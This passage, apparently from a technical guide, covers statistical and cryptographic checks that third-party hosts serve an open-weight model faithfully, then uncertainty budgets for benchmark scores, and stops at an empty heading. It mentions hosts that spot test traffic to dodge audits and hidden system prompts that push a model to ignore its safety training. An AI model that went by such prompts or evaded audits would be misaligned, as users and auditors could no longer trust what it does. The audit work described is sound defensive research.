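Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so its verifier tests its competitors. The company also uses the results in its marketing, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) recommends the company's own API alongside the latest scores. Moonshot now has a financial interest in some hosts too. China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company wanted up to 30% of what these hosts earn from Kimi K3. Lü's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) reported the following month that Amazon Bedrock had begun selling the model under such an arrangement. Moonshot could therefore gain by making some hosts look worse than they are and others look better.

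Outsiders can check much of the work, because Moonshot has published its test program and half of the 4,000 requests, with its API's responses, and EvalScope has built its own version from them. This guards against false scores, but the baseline could still be biased because trigger similarity treats whatever Moonshot's API did as correct. A host loses points, for example, if its model sensibly answers a question that the API sent to a search engine. An independent body could run the published weights to produce a second baseline, and the evaluator could then see whether a host fails against both.

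Hosts also have an incentive to tune for a public test. DigitalOcean considered doing this when Kimi K3 was producing malformed tool calls. The fault occurred when the model was free to choose whether to call a tool, and disappeared when the software forced it to call one. Forcing a call every time would have fixed the benchmark results, because a tool call was appropriate for every request in the benchmark. DigitalOcean rejected the idea because real customers would have received tool calls they didn't need.

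Tuning is welcome when it removes the fault the test was built to find, as most of DigitalOcean's changes did. To catch tuning that doesn't, a test set should include requests where the right response is to do nothing, as Moonshot's older set does. Some requests should stay private, and new ones should be added regularly.

None of this would stop a host that recognises test traffic and treats it differently. OpenRouter's documentation says that its GPQA-Diamond runs always use a temperature of 0.5, and the questions are public, so a host could easily recognise these runs. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a way to verify a host's outputs, describes a similar weakness in checks made only at temperature zero, because a host could run the proper model at that setting and a degraded one at all others. Clark writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its hosts has deliberately lowered quality,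 though OpenRouter depends on those hosts for its business. Evaluators can make recognition harder by varying the settings and sending test requests from ordinary accounts at irregular times.

Finally, a host can pass every test and still have faults that no test covers. Llama Stack's *Provider Compatibility Matrix*, which records the API features that work on each host, shows Amazon Bedrock passing all 27 of its tests, but those tests cover only 20% of the listed features. Azure passed all 114 of its tests, which cover 86%, so its result is much better evidence of compatibility. Any report of a pass should list what the suite covered.

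Moonshot's six checks leave out refusals and added filters, so a pass gives a safeguard evaluator very little information. They also test long answers but not long inputs, though by the time of Kimi K3 the verifier included BEAM, a memory test with conversations of up to a million tokens. Developers can keep adding tests as people find new faults, but the tests will always come after the faults. Evaluators can reduce these gaps by repeating the suite on different days, which may catch the intermittent faults that Wu and colleagues describe. They can also compare the statistical pattern of a host's text with the reference's, which can reveal a changed model even when every task succeeds.

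## Testing whether a host's outputs match the reference statistically

Running a full benchmark is a slow way to discover that a host has changed a model. Moonshot's suite takes about 240 GPU-hours, and a change may not affect any of its tasks. A statistical test compares the host's text directly with the reference's, whether or not the answers are right, and may cost only a few cents.

Several simple ways of checking a host against the reference fail. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to various hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the answers never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family and developer, but questions about its size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. The researchers also trained classifiers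 to tell a model's text from an 8-bit copy's, but these did no better than guessing. Quantization changes a single answer too little to recognise, so the evaluator has to compare many answers at once.

### Comparing two samples of text

For any prompt, a model has a distribution of answers, meaning every answer it might give and the probability of each. The evaluator can't observe the reference's distribution, P, or the host's, Q, but can sample answers from each and test whether P and Q are the same. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

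Counting identical answers won't work. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so two samples of 50-token answers may have none in common even if both come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. From these counts they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

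MMD = (average match within the reference's sample) + (average match within the host's sample) − 2 × (average match between the two samples)

Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host. If a reference answer and a host answer also agree at 12, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

Chance alone can make the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) differ from zero. To judge whether an MMD of 6 is large, the evaluator shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this about a thousand times. If only 1% of the shuffles give 6 or more, a difference that large would be unusual for a host running the reference model.

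Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model being compared. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against copies that were quantized or that watermarked their output with a hidden statistical pattern to mark it as machine-written. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, a difference few evaluators would care about. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

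"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports an audit of 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each serving a Llama model on one of nine hosts. An endpoint passed if its outputs statistically matched those of Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including every model on Perplexity. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than $1.

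These verdicts are too old to guide a choice of host today, and that August Anyscale withdrew the service they covered. Newer audits using other methods still find that many hosts differ from a reference or from each other, but the MMD test has weaknesses. Cai and colleagues found that it rarely detected quantization in smaller models. With larger models, it flagged a host that used an 8-bit copy for only 20% of its answers no more often than it flagged a faithful host.

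The test can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B and found a difference every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%. An evaluator should therefore read a few answers from both the host and the reference before interpreting the result.

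### Ranking the host's answers

An evaluator who runs the reference can calculate how likely it would have been to write any given text, including the host's. Zhu and colleagues use this extra information in their rank-based uniformity test, which works as follows:

1. The evaluator sends the host 100 ordinary prompts and collects one short answer to each.
2. The reference answers each prompt 100 times.
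3. The evaluator scores every answer by how far down the reference's list of likely next tokens its words come, using the average logarithm of their positions.
4. For each prompt, the evaluator finds where the host's score ranks among the reference's 100 scores.

If the host runs the same model as the reference, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. If the host's model tends to choose words to which the reference assigns low probability, its ranks will bunch at one end. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard method, measures how uneven the ranks are.

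Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods using 100 answers from the host for each. They varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged each method's statistical power over that range.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
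| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither method detects 8-bit copies well, so passing either test doesn't confirm that a host runs the model at 16 bits rather than 8. Both were far better at detecting hidden system prompts that encourage a model to ignore its safety training. The rank-based test averaged at least 0.86 for each of the six combinations of model and prompt. A safeguard evaluator could use it to look for instructions that a host has added without telling customers.

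### One-word answers

Short answers cost less than long ones, and even a single word can be informative when the model has to choose it at random. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while GPT-4o's answers clustered around 42, 37 and 57. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses these habits to identify models. For a total of $34.44, he asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, colours, animals and similar things in four languages, and measured how much their answers differed on a scale from 0 to 1.

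An evaluator verifies a model by checking that its fingerprint is within a maximum distance of the reference's. A stricter limit rejects more genuine copies but accepts fewer different models. When the limit was set so that both errors were equally common, each error rate was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120 requests. These rates are low enough for a first check but too high to justify accusing a host of serving a different model.

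Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model. Their median distance was 0.23, compared with 0.14 for two samples of one model's answers and 0.46 for two different models. Ten of the pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this by describing it as a bigger gap than two distinct models typically show. One pair, Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and Parasail, did exceed the 0.46 median, at 0.72. Updated weights or quantization that the developer permits could explain such gaps without any deception. The method excludes models whose reasoning can't be switched off, because their answers come after a hidden calculation rather than straight from the prompt.

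A related method, IRIS, can estimate how often a host substitutes another model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for short random strings and count those that look unusual for the reference. If f is the share of unusual strings from the host, a the share from the reference and q the share from the suspected substitute, the share of requests that went to the substitute is

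ε = (f − a) / (q − a)

For example, if the share of unusual strings is 5% for the reference, 60% for the substitute and 21.5% for the host, then ε = 0.165 / 0.55 = 0.30. The evaluator needs samples from the actual substitute to know q. Without them, the method gives only a minimum for ε. Running a small trial with known models first shows how many requests the audit will need.

When 30% of requests went to a different model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful hosts. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart reasonably well. On live services, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to quantization and differences in GPU code. A test this sensitive will flag nearly every host, so the evaluator also needs to know how large each difference is.

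### Average and rare differences on seven routes

Wu and colleagues use two measures of how much a host's outputs differ from the reference's, because a host can be slightly wrong all the time or badly wrong occasionally. The method from Ventor-QTest needs only text from the host, but it needs probabilities from the reference.

To measure the average difference, the evaluator sends each of 12 prompts to the host 50 times and allows one token per reply. Each prompt asks for a digit chosen at random from a short list, sometimes with unequal odds. If r is the reference's probability of giving a reply and h is the host's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of h × ln(h / r) over all possible replies. For example, if the reference chooses 1 and 2 equally often but the host chooses 1 for 80% of its replies and 2 for the rest, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19.

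With only 50 replies, even a perfect host would usually score slightly above zero by chance. Wu and colleagues simulate this effect and subtract it, so a perfect host should score close to zero. The 600 replies give a 90% chance of detecting an average divergence of about 0.03 and cost around a third of a cent.

To detect rare differences, the evaluator has the host generate 20 passages of 500 tokens each. For each token, the evaluator calculates the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the reference gave that token, and subtracts the average surprisal expected under the reference's distribution at that point. If the host behaves like the reference, these differences largely cancel out over a passage. Wu and colleagues report the results for all 20 passages because an average alone could hide a single bad run. This part takes more computation, since the evaluator has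 to query the reference 10,000 times.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was tested on seven routes, with DeepSeek's own API as the reference. As a control, the API was also tested against itself. The table also gives each route's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line.

| Route | Average divergence | Median passage deviation | Largest passage deviation | Terminal-Bench score |
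|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's API (control) | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 50.6% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 58.4% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.060 | 37.1% |

All six third-party routes differed significantly from the reference in average divergence, but their order changed when they were ranked by worst passage. Aliyun had by far the largest average divergence, but its worst passage was unremarkable. StreamLake had the smallest median deviation but the second-largest maximum.

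Neither measure predicted accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The seven routes scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, a difference of about ten questions, and their uncertainty intervals overlapped. Routes with larger passage deviations did not score lower. Average divergence did not predict scores on Terminal-Bench either, where Ark and StreamLake scored higher than DeepSeek's own API.

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at DigitalOcean, which had the largest passage deviations and the lowest Terminal-Bench score. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how many model requests each usually took on five other routes. DigitalOcean solved 82.6% of the shortest tasks and 13.6% of the longest. One explanation is that longer tasks give the model more chances to make a serious mistake, so rare large deviations do more harm.

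The evidence for this is weak, and Wu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The five other routes also did worse on longer tasks, falling from 76.5% to 28.2%. DigitalOcean was 6 points ahead of them on the shortest group of tasks, then 31, 19 and 15 points behind on the next three, so its disadvantage did not grow steadily with length. Of its 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which a slow server could cause even if every token were correct. The benchmark and the statistical tests also ran at different times. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both at the same time and give the agent enough time to finish.

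### Replaying the host's tokens

The tests so far treat the host's answers as random samples. An evaluator who has the weights can do better by checking the host's choices one token at a time. In the Token-DiFR method, the evaluator gives the reference the prompt and the host's complete answer. In one pass, the reference calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token at each position. This is faster than generating an answer because the computer processes all the positions at once.

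At a temperature of zero, the host should have picked the token with the highest logit. If it picked another, the evaluator records the gap:

gap = (logit of the reference's choice) − (logit of the host's choice)

If the reference gives "Queens" a logit of 20.1 and "New" 20.0, a host that outputs "New" has a gap of 0.1, which rounding could easily cause. A gap of 3 is much harder to explain by rounding. Most gaps are zero, so the evaluator averages them over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

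At temperatures above zero, engines such as vLLM add a random number to each logit before they pick the highest total. If the host lets the evaluator set the random seed and uses a known sampling procedure, the evaluator can add the same numbers and calculate the gap as before. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly. If the host hides its sampling procedure, the evaluator can use this check only at temperature zero.

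*DiFR* reports experiments on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the reference almost perfectly, while detecting a cache stored in FP8 usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the host and evaluator used different types of GPU, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect that the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

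The evaluator also has to decide which differences to tolerate. When the researchers ran the largest model on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, with the same weights and precision, the gaps were about as large as those from an FP8 cache. They left these runs out of their main baseline. Another evaluator might reasonably include them, but would then miss some faults that the stricter baseline catches.

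In November 2025, the researchers audited five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, replaying about half a million tokens from each. They first ran the reference at several precisions to measure the gap each produced. Groq's gap fell between those for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 16-bit arithmetic with an FP8 cache, close to what it advertised. SiliconFlow's gap was near that of the FP8 copy, which also matched its description. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had larger gaps. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the gap probably came from an older chat template with a different system prompt, so an evaluator should compare prompts before attributing a gap to the weights.

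When a host returns log-probabilities with its text, the evaluator can compare them directly with the reference's test vectors. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that software alone allows, though small differences between engines and GPUs remain. In March 2025, three of the eight services they listed as offering open models returned no log-probabilities, and none returned a full set. Because the host controls these numbers, they are weaker evidence than an independent replay.

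### Checks that need the host's help

To show that it runs the right model, a host can send a fingerprint of its activations along with its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, and there are thousands of them for each token. In Activation-DiFR, the host compresses them into a short list using a random rule it shares with the evaluator. The evaluator does the same calculation on the reference and compares the two lists. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. According to *DiFR*, Activation-DiFR detects the same faults with 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

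Matching fingerprints prove that the correct model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A dishonest host could write an answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the correct one to produce the fingerprints. That would remove most of the savings from cheating, so the method works best against hosts that want to save money. An honest host with a faulty sampler would also pass, because the fingerprints don't cover how the host picks tokens.

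Verifiable computation offers stronger evidence. The host produces a mathematical proof that it carried out a calculation correctly, and the evaluator can check the proof without repeating the calculation. But these proofs are very slow to produce. *DiFR* cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

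*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a few randomly chosen requests. The host first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It also commits to the logits behind each answer. For each audited request, it proves how far those logits are from the ones the committed model would produce at full precision. Rounding gives small distances, while a different model or a lower precision gives larger ones.

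If a host cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a cheating answer has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure per audited request is 0.1%. About 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of catching the host at least once. That is few proofs for a service that handles billions of requests a day, and Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1%. This works only if the host can't tell audits from ordinary requests, and a host that cheats on far fewer than 10% of requests could escape detection. Much of the proof system exists to keep a company's weights secret. With an open-weight model, an evaluator who has GPUs can recalculate the logits without a proof.

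The third option is hardware attestation. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a record of the software and weights inside, and the evaluator compares that record with the hashes in the reference's manifest. If they match, the evaluator knows which files and programs handled the request, as long as NVIDIA's hardware is secure and the record covers everything that affects the answer. A router or filter outside the protected area could still change what the customer receives.

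Attestation adds little overhead on a busy server. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU with 64 simultaneous requests, and with attestation it generated 3% fewer tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues cite a higher estimate of about 20%. The main obstacle is adoption, since a host needs suitable GPUs and software that outsiders can inspect. Hosts with their own chips, such as Groq and Cerebras, can't use NVIDIA's version.

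Attestation has the same limit as a hash check and would have passed Patodiya's broken Ollama files. An evaluator still has to test the attested configuration once to know what scores to expect from it.

### Choosing a check

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they require from the host. The costs are examples from the studies, which used different models and standards of proof.

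| Check | Needed from the host | Cost | Change it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Text | About 250 answers per test, under $1 | Fine-tuning, a different model, some quantization |
| Rank-based test | Text | 100 answers, plus 10,000 from the reference | Hidden system prompts, many 4-bit copies |
| Single-token fingerprint | One-word answers | About 120 requests, a few cents at most | A different model, very large differences between hosts |
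| IRIS | Short random strings | Set by a trial run | A different model on 30% of requests |
| Ventor-QTest, average | One-token answers | 600 requests, about 0.3 cents | An average divergence of about 0.03 |
| Ventor-QTest, rare | 20 long passages | 10,000 reference queries | Occasional large deviations |
| Token-DiFR | Text at temperature zero, or a shared seed | 300 to 5,000 tokens, replayed once | 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache |
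| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | From 2 tokens, usually a few bytes each | 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache |
| IMMACULATE | Commitments and proofs | About 1% of speed | Cheating on 10% or more of requests |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable GPUs and signed records | About 3% to 20% of speed | Any change to the attested files |

An evaluator who has already built a reference implementation should probably start with Token-DiFR at temperature zero. It is sensitive and needs no special access. The evaluator can also compare the host's gap with gaps from known changes, as in the Llama audit. The one-token test in Ventor-QTest is a good alternative for an evaluator who can't run the weights but can get probabilities from the developer's API.

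A host that can recognise test traffic can defeat any check that relies only on requests and replies, including the functional suites, so these methods are much better at finding mistakes than at catching deliberate cheating. They also can't replace the functional suites, because most of these methods never exercise a tool parser. Each result applies only to the period of the test.

### What a detected difference means

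A host's distance from the reference is only loosely related to the quality of its outputs. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on a programming test and found that MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between pairs of endpoints. Some distant pairs had almost the same accuracy because both endpoints gave wrong answers, but different ones. In Wu and colleagues' results, Aliyun had the largest average divergence but solved only three fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than DeepSeek's API.

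A detected difference shows that the reference's score may not transfer to the host, but not that the host would score lower. An evaluator who finds one should either publish the score for the reference alone or rerun the evaluation on the host, which is necessary to show whether the host is worse.

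## Building an uncertainty budget for a score

Interpreting a gap between two hosts' scores requires knowing how uncertain each score is. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Many evaluators publish error bars, but these often cover only the source of uncertainty that was easiest to measure.

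Metrologists have shared a procedure for building an uncertainty budget since the 1990s. The procedure is in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. JCGM wrote it for physical quantities, but most of its steps also work for a test score.

### The procedure

The evaluator first writes a measurement model, an equation that contains every quantity that could noticeably change the result. For a model's score, a simple version is

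Y = S + d(items) + d(runs) + d(host) + d(date) + d(grader) + d(elicitation)

Here Y is the measurand, S is the observed score, and each d is a correction for one source of error. The best estimate of most corrections is zero. For example, an evaluator can't tell whether the questions in a test happen to be slightly easier than others of the same kind. The budget records the uncertainty in each of these estimates.

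The evaluator then expresses the uncertainty of each correction as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. JCGM distinguishes two ways to find it. A Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of n runs has a standard uncertainty of s/√n. A Type B evaluation uses any other evidence, such as earlier studies, a supplier's specifications or experience. For example, if a host promises that its software updates won't move a score by more than one point either way, and every value in that range seems equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 1/√3, or about 0.58 points.

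According to JCGM, an uncertainty estimated from prior information (Type B) can be as reliable as one calculated from repeated runs (Type A). A standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about 24%, so a good earlier study can give a more reliable estimate than a few new runs.

Each source also has a sensitivity coefficient, c, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. A correction already expressed in points has a sensitivity of 1. For inputs in other units, the evaluator can measure the coefficient. For example, if it is unclear whether a host sampled at a temperature of 0.9 or 1.0, the evaluator can run the reference implementation at both and see how many points the score changes.

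If the sources are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √( (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + … + (cₙuₙ)² )

If the errors from two sources are correlated, the sum under the root also needs a covariance term, 2 × c₁ × c₂ × cov(1, 2). Because the sum uses squares, the largest uncertainties dominate it. Independent uncertainties of 3 points and 1 point combine to 3.2 points, so removing the smaller one would reduce the total by only 0.2.

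Finally, the evaluator multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, k, to get the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, the range around the result should contain the measurand's value about 95% of the time if the errors are roughly normally distributed and the estimates are based on enough data.

### Sources of uncertainty in a score

| Source | What varies | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
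| Items | Which questions the test happens to include | Spread of scores across questions |
| Runs | Random sampling and rounding | Repeat the test on the same host |
| Host | Precision, engine, template, parsers | Run the test on several hosts |
| Date | Updates and traffic | Repeat the test in different weeks |
| Grader | Mistakes and inconsistency in marking | Regrade the same answers, and check some by hand |
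| Elicitation | Prompt, tools and token budget | Try reasonable alternatives |

Evaluators report run-to-run variation more often than any other source of uncertainty, and it is often small. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centric model, reports three runs of each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, although one model's scores on a 100-question test had a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

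A small spread between runs can give false confidence, because repeating a test doesn't measure the uncertainty from anything that stayed fixed. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model with different random seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. It warns against reading this as a confidence interval, because all three runs used the same questions, and the choice of questions is the largest source of uncertainty.

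In one experiment in *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a search program started from a set of samples written by a language model and tried to solve 120 tasks. The number of solved tasks had a standard deviation of 0.19 when the researchers repeated the search four times from one saved set, but 2.24 when they drew three new sets. An error bar based on the saved set alone would have been more than ten times too small. An evaluator who repeats a test on only one host can underestimate uncertainty in the same way.

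A language model used as a judge is a source of uncertainty that is easy to overlook. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one such judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero. On a test of 198 questions, that would be 32 changed verdicts. If each change was equally likely to raise or lower the score, regrading the same answers would typically move the score by almost three percentage points. Many uncertainty budgets have no entry for this. *L2-Bench* (2026), a 1,000-task test of skills in language teaching, gives intervals that cover the choice of tasks and the variation between three runs, but acknowledges that they leave out the judge's uncertainty.

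*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a test based on detective cases, includes a complete uncertainty budget for the score from a single run. Scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.08. Scores on the 37 questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the standard error of their mean is 0.89/√37 = 0.15. The combined uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.17.

Even this budget may count run-to-run variation twice. If the question scores came from single runs, their spread already includes that variation before the 0.08 is added. JCGM warns against such double-counting. The effect here is small, but the mistake is common with test scores because the usual formula for a percentage combines two sources of uncertainty without listing them separately.

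### A fixed test or a wider class of questions

Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 198 questions. The usual formula treats each answer as an independent draw with an 80% chance of being right:

u = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 198) = 2.84 points

A score's total variance comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of a single run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise, and uses the law of total variance to show that their variances add up to the total. If the total variance of a score on 198 questions is 8.1, and repeated runs on those questions have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, prediction noise accounts for 4.0 of the variance. The remaining 4.1 is data noise, which also has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. Averaging many runs would remove the prediction noise but not the data noise.

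Whether the second part belongs in the budget depends on the measurand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test. In this example, the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is 2.0 points for one run and shrinks towards zero with more runs. The uncertainty in generalized accuracy is 2.84 points for one run, and no number of runs will bring it below 2.0.

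Evaluators often report one number without saying whether it is accuracy on the test's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on questions of that kind (generalized accuracy). According to NIST's *New Report*, the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy when there is no good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

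An evaluator checking a host against a reference can use benchmark accuracy, because the host and the reference answer the same questions and the evaluator only wants to know whether the host changes the result. An evaluator claiming that a model is good at graduate-level science needs generalized accuracy. They also have to assume that the questions can be treated as a random sample, since test writers don't draw them at random from a list of all possible questions. If the writers preferred questions that earlier models got wrong, the formula won't correct for it.

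Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model gives every language model an ability and every question a difficulty, and assumes that

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A language model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 35% chance on one of difficulty 2. The difficulties are assumed to follow a normal distribution, and the software estimates that distribution along with the abilities.

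Keller and colleagues applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave about the same generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also showed where the uncertainty came from. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to answer the same argument question differently from run to run. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore add questions to the table test and runs to the argument test.

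The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that difficulties are normally distributed, which may fail on a small or unusual test. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. They can also add a term for each host to the equation, which makes the method useful for comparing hosts when some have results for only part of a test.

### Measuring the spread between hosts

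ISO 5725 is the international standard for measuring how much results vary within and between laboratories. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) reproduces the 2019 edition of its second part, which contains the basic method. The current edition, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), makes only minor corrections. The standard describes each result as

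y = m + B + e

With hosts in place of laboratories, m is the average over all hosts, B is how far one host's long-run average is from m, and e is the random error of a single run. The variances of B and e add up:

reproducibility variance = between-host variance + repeatability variance

To estimate how much scores vary between runs and between hosts, several hosts each run the same test repeatedly. In an invented example, six hosts ran the 198-question test four times each, and the standard deviation between runs on the same host was 2.0 points.

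| Host | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four runs | 80 | 79 | 81 | 78 | 74 | 80 |

The overall average is 78.7, and the six host averages have a variance of 6.27. Not all of that comes from the hosts. Even if they were identical, averages of four runs would vary by chance, with a variance of 2.0²/4 = 1.0. Subtracting this leaves the between-host variance:

6.27 − 1.00 = 5.27, a standard deviation of 2.3 points

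Adding the repeatability variance of 4.0 gives a reproducibility variance of 9.27, or a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If two evaluators each run this test once, on different hosts, their scores will differ by up to about 8.4 points in 95% of cases. If they both use the same host, this limit falls to 5.5 points.

Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative number because the hosts happened to agree more closely than chance would predict. The standard then sets the between-host variance to zero, but this doesn't prove that the hosts are identical.

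The balance between the two parts varies from model to model, as Higton and colleagues found.

### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model does on questions of this kind, averaged over the hosts that sell it, during one week of November, using the developer's recommended settings. This definition fixes the date and the elicitation, so neither needs an entry in the uncertainty budget. The evaluator runs the test once on one host.

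A language model grades the answers and passes 155 of 198, or 78.3%. People checked 540 correct answers from earlier runs and found that this grader wrongly failed 11 of them, or 2%. If it never passes a wrong answer, the corrected score is 78.3 / 0.98, or about 80%. The 2% error rate has a standard uncertainty of 0.6 points. At this score, each extra point of error rate raises the corrected score by about 0.8 points, so the grader contributes 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.5 points, to the score's uncertainty.

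| Source | Evidence | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | Formula for a percentage, 198 questions | 2.84 | 59% |
| Host | Six-host study | 2.3 | 39% |
| Grader | 540 answers checked by hand | 0.5 | 2% |
| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | 3.7 | 100% |
| Expanded | k = 2 | 7.4 | |

The result is 80% ± 7.4 points. The budget has no separate line for run-to-run variation because the 2.84 already includes it. An evaluator who added the 2.0 again would get a combined uncertainty of 4.2.

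An uncertainty budget also helps an evaluator decide how to spend money. The table shows what happens if the evaluator can afford six runs instead of one.

| Plan | Combined | Expanded |
|---|---|---|
| One run on one host | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Six runs on one host | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| One run on each of six hosts | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Averaging six runs on one host reduces only the random variation between runs. Running the evaluation once on each of six hosts costs about the same and also reduces the effect of differences between hosts. To reduce the uncertainty further, the evaluator needs more questions.

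The host entry depends on the measurand. Someone measuring a single named service should leave it out, which gives an expanded uncertainty of 5.8 points. Someone using a score from one host to predict the score on another needs a host entry larger than 2.3 points, because both hosts can differ from the average. The standard uncertainty of the difference between the two hosts is √2 × 2.3, or 3.2 points.

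### Comparing two hosts on the same questions

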